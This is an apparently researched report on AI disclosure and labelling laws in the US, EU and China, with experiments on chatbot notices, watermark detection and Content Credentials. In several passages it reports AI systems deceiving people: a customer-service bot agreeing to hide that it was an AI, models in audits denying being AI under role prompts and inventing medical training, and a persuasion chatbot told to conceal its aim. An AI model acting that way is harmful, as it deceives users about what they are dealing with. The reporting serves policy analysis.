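| New York, November 2025 | Companions designed for a lasting relationship | Always | Start (once a day is enough), then every 3 hours | No | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Bots able to sustain a relationship | If misleading | Start | No | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater; users can sue |
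| Hawaii, 2026 | As New York | If misleading | Start | During a self-harm crisis | $500 to $10,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | As California SB 243 | Always | Start, then every 3 hours | Yes | Up to $7,500 per violation; users can sue |
| Connecticut SB 5, January 2027 | As California SB 243 | If misleading | Start, then every 3 hours | Yes | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation |
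| Colorado, January 2027 | Conversational AI open to the public | Always | Start, then every 3 hours | No | $5,000 per violation; each output counts |
| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | As New York | If misleading | Start | No | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater; users can sue |
| Rhode Island, January 2027 | As New York | Always | Start, then every 3 hours | No | Up to $15,000 a day |
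| Georgia, July 2027 | As New York | Always | Start, then every 3 hours | No | $10,000 per knowing violation |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, July 2027 | As Colorado | If misleading | Start | No | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |

Lawyers read some of these provisions differently. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives October 2026 as Connecticut's starting date. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) gives 2027, as Eichen and Leong do, but treats Washington as the only state that bars bots from claiming to be human to any user.

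That ban requires more engineering than a notice rule does. A company can satisfy a notice rule by adding a banner, without changing the chatbot. To stop the chatbot from ever claiming to be human, the company has to control what the model writes, including in role play, Eichen and Leong think. Max's banner might have satisfied New York's rule, but Max's answer would break Washington's.

The laws require operators to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person, but let operators choose the wording. They usually require more frequent notices for children. Washington, Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii require one every hour, and six states let operators use a permanent visible label instead of timed messages.

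Utah takes the lightest approach, and its law includes a safe harbour. A business can avoid penalties if its AI discloses what it is at the start and throughout the conversation, even if the AI then fails to answer a direct question properly. This gives companies that worry about how their chatbots might answer a reason to label them permanently.

Apart from these statutes, the federal ban on deceptive business practices already requires disclosure when customers don't expect a bot and its presence is likely to affect their choices, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

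Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws broadly, including those on chatbots. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for legislation that would override them but spare those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and many of the chatbot laws are partly about children. In September 2026 Tobey and colleagues still listed all 12 chatbot laws as in force or on schedule to take effect, while Congress was considering several chatbot bills of its own.

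### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. It covers far more than companion chatbots and sales. It binds whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, whereas the American laws mostly bind whoever offers the chatbot to the public or uses it in business.

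In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) listed four conditions for the duty to apply. The system must

1. be an AI system, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office reply,
2. be intended for a two-way exchange, which excludes a spam filter,
3. deal with the person directly, and
4. deal with a natural person and not only with other software.

The third condition excludes employees who answer customers with the help of AI suggestions. But a company cannot escape the duty just by giving staff the chance to step in. A person must have properly reviewed the AI's output and sent it.

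Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this is already obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience, which may include children and old people, would have "almost no doubt". General knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot or a lifelike robot pet does not.

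The American "if misleading" test reverses the default by requiring disclosure only if a bot would mislead people, so the two rules differ over bots that most people would recognize but some would not. A separate exception lets investigators use an undercover AI agent if the law authorizes it, but AI that takes crime reports on a public hotline must still be disclosed.

Providers may choose the form of disclosure. The Commission suggests banners, greetings, spoken statements and visible symbols, but rules out relying only on a clause in the terms and conditions, a watermark that people can't perceive, a tone, or a vague word such as "assistant". Siri's answers to Walsh would not comply. One prominent notice is usually enough, but AI companions, systems that give financial or health advice, and systems used by children are likely to need reminders. The AI must also say what it is whenever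 someone asks or seems confused about it.

The guidelines require the most of AI agents that book, buy or write to people for a user. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and who it is acting for. If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people, the provider must build it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

Article 50(1) mentions only the artificial nature of the system. The duty to name the principal is the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind courts. The person who receives a message may find the principal's name more useful than knowing that the sender is artificial, much as people who see a drone over their garden usually want to know whose it is. The Commission suggests that agents could prove both that they are artificial and whom they act for with credentials from the EU's planned digital identity wallets.

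### One email under three laws

Suppose Anna, who designs gardens, tells an AI agent to arrange a visit to Ben, a homeowner who left his email address at a trade fair. The agent emails him from her account, proposes Tuesday at three and signs the message as Anna, who never sees it.

In Utah, assuming the email counts as part of a consumer transaction, Anna has to disclose the AI only if Ben clearly asks. He may never find out if he just agrees to Tuesday. If he writes "Is that really you?", lawyers could argue about whether his request was "clear and unambiguous".

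Maine's law requires a disclosure even if Ben doesn't ask, because a reasonable consumer would think Anna wrote the email. The statute doesn't specify when the disclosure must appear, but including it in the first message would be the safe choice. Someone who sued over a missing notice would not have to prove that the omission misled Ben.

If Ben lives in Germany and the agent is on the EU market, the law requires its maker to design it to disclose that it is an AI acting for Anna, perhaps in a label at the top of the email. If Anna had read the draft and sent it herself, the law would not require a notice, even if the email was word for word the same.

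Now suppose Anna is organizing a birthday party and Ben plays the accordion. If she is acting only as a private customer, Utah's and Maine's rules for businesses that deal with consumers no longer apply. The European duty still does, because the AI Act's exemption for personal use covers the user's obligations but not the maker's.

The companion-chatbot laws would probably not apply in either case, because the agent is not trying to maintain a relationship with Ben. The most detailed American laws therefore protect people who opened a chatbot themselves and mostly know what it is. Repeated notices may still help these users keep some emotional distance, but a stranger who gets an email from an agent needs a recognition signal more and has less legal protection.

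### How far the laws create a common signal

Leaving the wording open does little harm in itself, because English speakers can understand "I'm an AI", "you are chatting with a bot" and "this is an automated agent".

But a sentence takes longer to read than a symbol and is useless to someone who doesn't know the language. Software can't reliably find it if every company words it differently. The European Commission recommends standardized labels where they exist. According to its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated content but not Article 50(1), for which companies choose their own measures. The engineering standard IEEE 3152 is one attempt at common marks.

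The laws differ much more in what a missing disclosure means. In Utah it may mean only that nobody asked. In Maine it should mean that a person is writing, or that no reasonable consumer would mistake the chatbot for one. Under California's 2018 law it means almost nothing. An email rarely shows which law applies to its sender, so the recipient is like the officer who saw a red light without knowing whether the other ship followed British or Great Lakes rules.

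As a hypothetical example, if AI agents wrote 300 of every 1,000 first emails from strangers and disclosed it in 60% of those, 180 emails would carry a notice and 820 would not. AI agents would have written 120 of those 820, or about 15%.

In *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concedes that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but argues that notices from everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. That may be true while notices are new, but once people expect them, undisclosed bots will pass as human more easily, just as unlabelled AI images pass as real more easily when others are labelled.

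### Objections on speech and cost

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told California lawmakers that requiring all bots to disclose what they are, not just deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. The amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Some chatbots only deliver answers a person wrote in advance, and EFF argues that people also write the code of more sophisticated ones.

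The Assembly committee replied that a programmer does not decide what a generative model will output. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that constitutional protection may weaken as technology makes a program's output depend less directly on human choices. It also noted that the bill did not restrict what bots could discuss, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. But the committee admitted that some bots follow a person's message so closely that the rule could affect that person's rights.

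The court decision it relied on for disclosure rules came from New York. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of another disclosure law, which required social media companies to report how they defined matters such as hate speech. Requiring a single factual sentence about who is talking is much easier to defend, especially in a sale. It would be harder to defend for a bot that performs satire or posts its author's political opinions.

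Compliance costs depend on the duty. A fixed first message or a banner costs almost nothing, and the committee noted that many companies already used one. Making sure that a model never claims to be human is harder, because testers have to try many ways of getting it to do so. In one *WIRED* test that the committee describes, a customer-service bot from Bland AI agreed not to tell a patient that it was an AI, although it had been instructed to disclose this. The committee answered that software can now generate such test questions automatically, which lowers the cost but cannot guarantee that the model will pass every time.

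Companies also complain that laws differ from state to state. For disclosure alone, an operator could follow the strictest rules everywhere by showing a permanent label, giving a notice at the start, sending reminders every three hours to adults and every hour to children, and training its model not to claim to be human. The extra notices would cost little to send, but the Commission warns that people who see too many develop "banner blindness" and stop reading them.

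## What happens when people are told they are talking to an AI, 2019 to 2026

Lawmakers who require chatbots to identify themselves expect the notice to change how people respond. Two experiments published in 2019 found that it did, and that the change hurt whoever had deployed the bot. Several newer experiments have found much smaller effects or none.

### Two experiments from 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although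 it was just as competent.

The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the bot identified itself later in the call. Late disclosure helps the seller because the customer has already listened to the pitch as if a person were giving it. Most newer American chatbot laws require disclosure at the start.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 online participants play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Of these participants, 350 played with another person and 348 with a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so that they could separate the effect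 of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, so the algorithm was better than people at keeping its partner cooperative. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed that their partner was a bot, which cancelled the advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted to the end of the 50 rounds. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference. The algorithm may have caused part of the later gap, because it expects less from a partner who defects and then does less to reach mutual cooperation.

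### Newer experiments with calls and interviews

The closest recent counterpart to the sales calls is an experiment in freight. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on the Chinese platform YunYou Freight to different versions of a call from a chatbot offering a load. Drivers were about 11 percentage points less likely to respond when the chatbot opened by calling itself an AI.

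But the notice had no significant effect on whether drivers showed interest in the load. In Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the estimated change is an increase of 0.8 points, with a 95% margin of about three points either way. This estimate covers the same 10,703 calls as the estimate for responses, so many of the drivers who didn't respond may have turned the load down anyway.

Xu and colleagues also tried making the bot sound more human by adding fillers such as "um" and "uh". When this humanized bot disclosed what it was, it did about as well on responses as the plain undisclosed bot, and 15 points better on interest. But disclosure still reduced responses to the humanized bot by about 5.5 points.

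This is an awkward way to rescue disclosure, because it works by making a declared machine sound more like a person. In a sample call, the bot introduces itself as an AI, but when the driver asks what it wants, it says "I am the dispatcher". A driver who missed the opening phrase would have little reason to suspect a machine.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person. The experiment randomized 67,056 applications, and some applicants refused the AI interview, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Because the experiment compared AI with human interviewers, not disclosed with undisclosed AI, it can't measure how much disclosure itself worsens results. It does show that an AI can do well in a conversation even when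 some people decline to take part.

### Whether a notice changes anything

In chat, people seem to notice the label and carry on as before. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The experiment ran in the last week of July, just before the EU's disclosure duty began to apply. One group saw no notice, and a second saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

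| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference under 3.7 points as negligible, and the AI label's effect fell within that limit. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it, so inattention can't explain the result. People learned nothing new from the label, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a notice, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

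Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model on issues they had chosen because chatbots had already proved persuasive on them. They also required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so they could not see whether a notice would make people ignore the chatbot altogether, the reaction seen among the truck drivers.

Stronger wording does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any of the study's measures. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but they were still just as convinced that they had been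 right and no more willing to apologize or make amends.

Disclosing the instructions may have worked in one experiment, while the warning about flattery failed in the other, because the instructions revealed somebody else's specific purpose, whereas the warning described a general tendency that people may think affects only others. Flattery may also work on people who recognize it. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warning as without it.

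A commercial experiment suggests that the label needs to address the conversation itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 22.4% of shoppers chose a sponsored product from ordinary search results, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored products. Adding "Sponsored" labels to the products in a separate version of the chat did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers suspect that shoppers saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

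### Reminders in companion chatbots

New York and several other states want companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they expect little benefit for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and fear that reminders will deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turned to a chatbot because no person was available would be reminded of that every few hours.

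The two researchers also worry about privacy, because someone who has just been reminded that the listener is a machine may confide more, without the legal protection that covers a talk with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). Their opinion paper predicts these harms but does not measure them. They want studies of how to phrase reminders and how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

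The case for reminders is that some people lose track of what they are talking to. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* (2025) recounts how Thongbue Wongbandue left his home in New Jersey to meet a woman in New York who was actually a chatbot. Reuters, which first reported the story, found that the chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages. The first few texts pushed that notice off the screen, whereas a repeated notice would have reappeared. Supporters can also point out that someone who believes the character is real has no reason to ask whether it is.

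Each side has a different user in mind, and a timer treats both users the same way. The European Commission advises that an AI identify itself whenever someone seems confused. This comes closer to reaching the people who need to be told, but it relies on the software to detect confusion. The banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues neither helped nor hurt, but that is little evidence for either side, because participants held one eight-turn conversation and had no long attachment to the chatbot.

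### What models answer when asked

People can learn whether they are talking to a person or an AI from a notice on the screen or by asking. For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 503 British adults, of whom 62.6% had at some point been unsure which they were dealing with, mostly in customer service. Researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out which they were talking to.

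Only 31% of the replies asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), proposed a video call or tried to trick the software into revealing itself. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could insult a real match. A law such as Utah's, which often requires disclosure only after a clear request, would not cover most of these attempts.

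Asking a system directly whether it is an AI does not reliably get a true answer either. Across 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, the share of answers that disclosed being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The rate was 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 86% for GPT-5.1, 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13% for GPT-4o. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The phrasing of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did.

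Two other audits show how much disclosure depends on the role a model is given. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models 20 direct questions in English. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models with downloadable weights how they had acquired their expertise, a question that invites disclosure but doesn't demand it.

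| Test | Instructions to the model | Answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| Gausen and colleagues | A woman called Jane, aged 20 | Under 50% for most |
| Gausen and colleagues | The same, and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% for all |
| *RealityTest*, best six models | None | 75–91% |
| *RealityTest*, best six models | A role | 52–78% |
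| *RealityTest*, best six models | A role, and "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |
| Diep | None, or AI assistant | 99.8–99.9% |
| Diep | Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Diep | Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

In Diep's study, some models told to play a neurosurgeon described their medical school and residency. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the role prompt raised the rate at which models disclosed being an AI from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently disclose, but the role often kept them from doing so. Gausen and colleagues found that, even with a similar instruction, disclosure stayed below 25% when the prompt also told the model to deny being an AI.

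Suppose a caller is equally likely to be an AI or a person, and human callers always answer truthfully when asked which they are. If AIs disclose 90% of the time, a caller who says "I'm human" has a 9% chance of being an AI. If the operator has told the AI to hide that it is one, and it discloses only 5% of the time, the chance is 49%, barely below the 50% before asking.

### Telling without a notice

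The 98–99% of British participants who recognized an unlabelled chatbot were talking to a model that produced polished, fact-filled paragraphs on demand, in a setting where they could easily expect a chatbot. Their success is therefore weak evidence that people no longer need a notice. *RealityTest* cites less reassuring results, including a study in which listeners identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

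In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it did not. Giving a model a role therefore makes it harder to recognize, as well as less likely to disclose that it is an AI. Newer models are probably at least as good at passing for human.

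### Why companies may keep quiet

If telling customers that they are talking to an AI reduces sales, each company would like its competitors to disclose while it stays silent. In an invented market, companies A and B both sell by phone with AI callers. Each would make 100 sales per 1,000 calls if customers never worried about bots. A company that discloses loses 20 of its sales. Each company that hides its bots reduces both companies' sales by 15, because customers who discover they were fooled stop answering unknown numbers. Each cell lists A's sales first and B's second.

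| | B discloses | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 80, 80 | 65, 85 |
| A hides | 85, 65 | 70, 70 |

Each company makes five more sales per 1,000 calls by hiding that its caller is an AI, whatever the other does. Both therefore hide it and make 70 sales each, although they would have made 80 each if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma rather than one of Lewis's coordination problems. A voluntary promise to disclose would last only until one company broke it. A legal duty changes the outcome if the expected penalty is worth more than the five extra sales, which requires somebody to look for violations. California's 2018 law probably falls short because it has no penalty of its own.

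Economists know of markets where nearly all sellers end up disclosing the quality of their goods because they can prove it. Those with the best goods disclose first, and buyers then assume the worst of the rest, which pushes others to disclose too. By the same logic, if human callers had proof of being human that software couldn't copy, they would offer it, and customers would assume that callers who didn't were bots. Just saying they are human isn't enough, because a bot can say the same.

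The dilemma also disappears if disclosing an AI is less damaging than hiding it, and some evidence suggests that it is. The AI label did not make the chatbot less persuasive, and disclosure did not measurably reduce truck drivers' interest in a load. In *Automated Versus Human Agents* (2025), Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues pooled 327 studies and found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. But in 13 experiments summarized in *LLM or Human?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people and organizations are trusted less when they disclose using AI.

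Much of the disagreement may be explained by whether people already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly everyone did in the chat window, where the notice did no harm. In the 2019 phone calls, customers had taken the caller for a person, and the notice greatly reduced sales. If this explanation is right, companies will disclose voluntarily mainly where people already know. The drop in 2019 was smaller among customers with experience of AI, so there is some hope that it will fade on the phone too. Repeating those sales calls with a current voice model would test this.

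Disclosing a chatbot's purpose hurts a campaign even more. The campaign that revealed its chatbot's instructions lost half its persuasive effect, and participants judged its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Campaigns are unlikely to reveal this information voluntarily if their opponents don't.

A deployer can make a model hide that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its prompt. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to identify themselves when asked, whatever the deployer's instructions. That would move the duty to disclose from the deployer, which loses sales by disclosing, to the developer. But developers compete too, and one whose model always identifies itself as an AI could lose customers to another whose model will pose as a human.

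## Labels on AI-generated content, 2021 to 2026

AI-generated pictures and recordings keep circulating after they are made, and the people who share them may crop them, compress them or photograph them off a screen. Their labels have to last longer than a chatbot's notice, which is needed only during the conversation, so engineers have worked mainly on keeping the labels attached. Lawmakers have had to decide who must attach them and to what.

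### Four ways to mark content

| Method | What the maker does | How others read it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible label | Puts "AI" on a picture, or a spoken sentence in a recording | By looking or listening | Someone crops or cuts it out |
| Signed metadata | Attaches a signed record to the file | With software that checks the signature | Someone takes a screenshot, or a website removes the record |
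| Watermark | Hides a pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words | With a detector for that watermark | Someone paraphrases the text, or has another AI redraw the picture |
| Log or fingerprint | Keeps a copy or short description of what its system produces | By having the maker's records searched | The maker deletes the records |

People can notice only the visible or audible label without a tool. The other three signals are machine-readable, so they don't help anyone who doesn't think to check for them.

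A log is the simplest of these. The provider stores each text its system writes and searches the log for any passage someone submits. For pictures, it can store a fingerprint instead. Software shrinks the picture to a tiny grid, notes which squares are brighter than their neighbours, and saves the result as a string of perhaps 64 ones and zeros. A recompressed copy gives nearly the same string, so the provider looks for stored strings that differ in only a few places. Nobody can remove the record by altering the file, because the provider stores it separately. But the provider has to keep records of what its users made, and the search covers only its own system's output.

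### One picture with Content Credentials

Content Credentials are the best-known form of signed metadata. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It relies on a hash and a digital signature. The hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The signature authenticates the record and shows which company signed it.

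In an invented example, a magazine designer asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded market square, brightens the sky in an editing program, and posts the result on a social network.

| Stage | What the software signs | What has to survive | Where the record can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | That an AI model made the picture, when, and the hash of its pixels | The generator's record | The designer copies the picture by screenshot |
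| Editor | The edits, the hash of the new pixels and a link to the first record | Both records | The program doesn't support the standard and saves the file without them |
| Platform | That it resized the picture, and the hash of the smaller version | All three records | The platform strips metadata to save space or protect privacy |
| Viewer | Nothing | The records and a way to open them | The app doesn't display them |

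Brightening the sky changes the pixels, so the generator's hash no longer matches. If the editing program left the old record as it was, a checker would report tampering. The program therefore verifies the old record, stores it inside a new one and signs the whole. The platform has the same problem when it compresses the picture, even though viewers wouldn't notice the change.

The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks each signature against a list of trusted certificates and shows the history. If the platform has dropped the records, a watermark may still carry a number that leads the software to a copy of the history stored online.

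A valid signature shows who signed the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. A missing record proves even less, because most ordinary photographs have never had one.

### How a detector finds a watermark

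Watermark detection is statistical. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding token are used to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The model then picks favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can repeat each division and count the favoured tokens.

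Text without the watermark should contain about 50% favoured tokens. The table assumes that watermarked text contains 60%.

| Length | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens found | Chance that unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |

The excess is 20% in every row, but in a short text it could easily be due to chance. If a website ran this detector on a million human-written posts of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and flagged every post with 120 or more favoured tokens, it would wrongly flag about 2,800. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more AI-written posts. Text that allows little choice of words, such as a quoted statute, is hard to watermark at any length.

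A picture has millions of pixels, so a watermark spread across them can be extremely faint and still be clearly detectable. It can also survive cropping and compression, which destroy a hash match. But determined people can remove watermarks, and someone who learns to copy one could put it on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

### China's two labels

China has the most detailed labelling rules. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in March 2025 together with a compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are data inside the file.

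AI services must add an explicit label where their output could confuse or mislead the public, as with cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic scenes. The label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesized". On a picture, the characters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side. On a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

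The implicit label goes into the metadata and records that the content is synthetic and which service made it, along with a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Platforms have to check what people upload and choose one of three notices:

1. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no such label but the uploader declares AI use, it tells them that the content may be AI-generated.
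3. If there is neither, but the platform finds an explicit label or other traces of AI, it tells them that it suspects AI generation.

The platform then adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata. The platform thus becomes a second sender of the signal, so a label missed at one stage can still be added at another. Viewers can also tell from the wording how good the evidence is. However, an imperfect detector can put the third notice on a genuine video.

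Users can ask a service for output without an explicit label. The service must then keep a record for at least six months and tell the users that the duty to label passes to them. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and no one may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. The rules therefore address both missing and false signals, as Rule 20 and the duty to carry lights do for ships.

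### The European Union's marks and icons

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable by machine. Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use the systems professionally, to label deep fakes and some published text in a way people can notice without special tools.

#### What providers embed

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) concluded in the code that no single technique is good enough for most content. The code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because one may survive where the other fails. Logs and fingerprints are optional and don't suffice alone.

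Text copied from a chat window can't hold metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for such text, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens. Providers must offer the public free detection tools, but they may restrict the detector for this kind of text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because its results can mislead. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check whether AI generated a pasted paragraph.

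Each watermark also needs its own detector. If a viewer had to try 20 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of genuine pictures would set off at least one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. The second draft went further and required a publicly readable watermark on audio, images and video, according to the law firm Freshfields.

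#### What deployers show

The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist. The magazine's flooded square therefore counts even if the town doesn't exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The maker needn't intend to deceive anyone. Content that would fool children or old people may count if they are likely to see it.

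The EU's icon consists of the capital letters "AI", alone or with the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". It comes in black or white, solid or half-transparent, and anyone may use it for free. In user tests, people understood the icon better when it included one of these words, but the code only encourages deployers to include one. Deployers may also design their own label as long as "AI" is its main element.

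| Content | Where and when the disclosure must appear |
|---|---|
| Image | On the picture, where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner |
| Video | At the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | In a spoken sentence at the start, with reminders where appropriate; also as an icon if there is a screen |
| Published text | At the top, for example near the headline |
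| Evident art, satire or fiction | Where it doesn't spoil the work, such as beside it, in the credits or on the ticket |

In every case, people must get the information by the time they first encounter the content, without having to click. The code's own example of end credits is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

The lighter labelling rule for art covers a film with a digitally de-aged actor, but not an advertisement in which AI-generated customers demonstrate a product. If a work both informs and entertains, the European Commission wants the standard label.

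Under European rules, AI-generated text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, a publisher can omit the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check isn't enough. If AI rewords the text after the editor has approved it, it needs a label even if a journalist wrote the original. Because an article written by AI can appear without a label once an editor has checked it, a missing label on news text doesn't mean that a person wrote it, but at best that someone takes responsibility for it.

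People who make deep fakes for purely private purposes don't have to label them, and neither do platforms that only carry other people's content. The machine-readable marks should still be in the file, but viewers won't see them unless the platform looks for them. The code merely encourages platforms to preserve the metadata. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominently marking deceptive content as one of the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks to society.

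#### Who signed, and when the duties began

On 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories; 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section, but xAI, Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs did not. The news publishers that signed are mostly Greek and Lithuanian. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026).

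Both duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) notes that visible labels got no extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies had little time to prepare. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, 13 days before the rules took effect. It postponed the guidelines' formal adoption until translations were ready.

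### California, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and must offer a free detection tool. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

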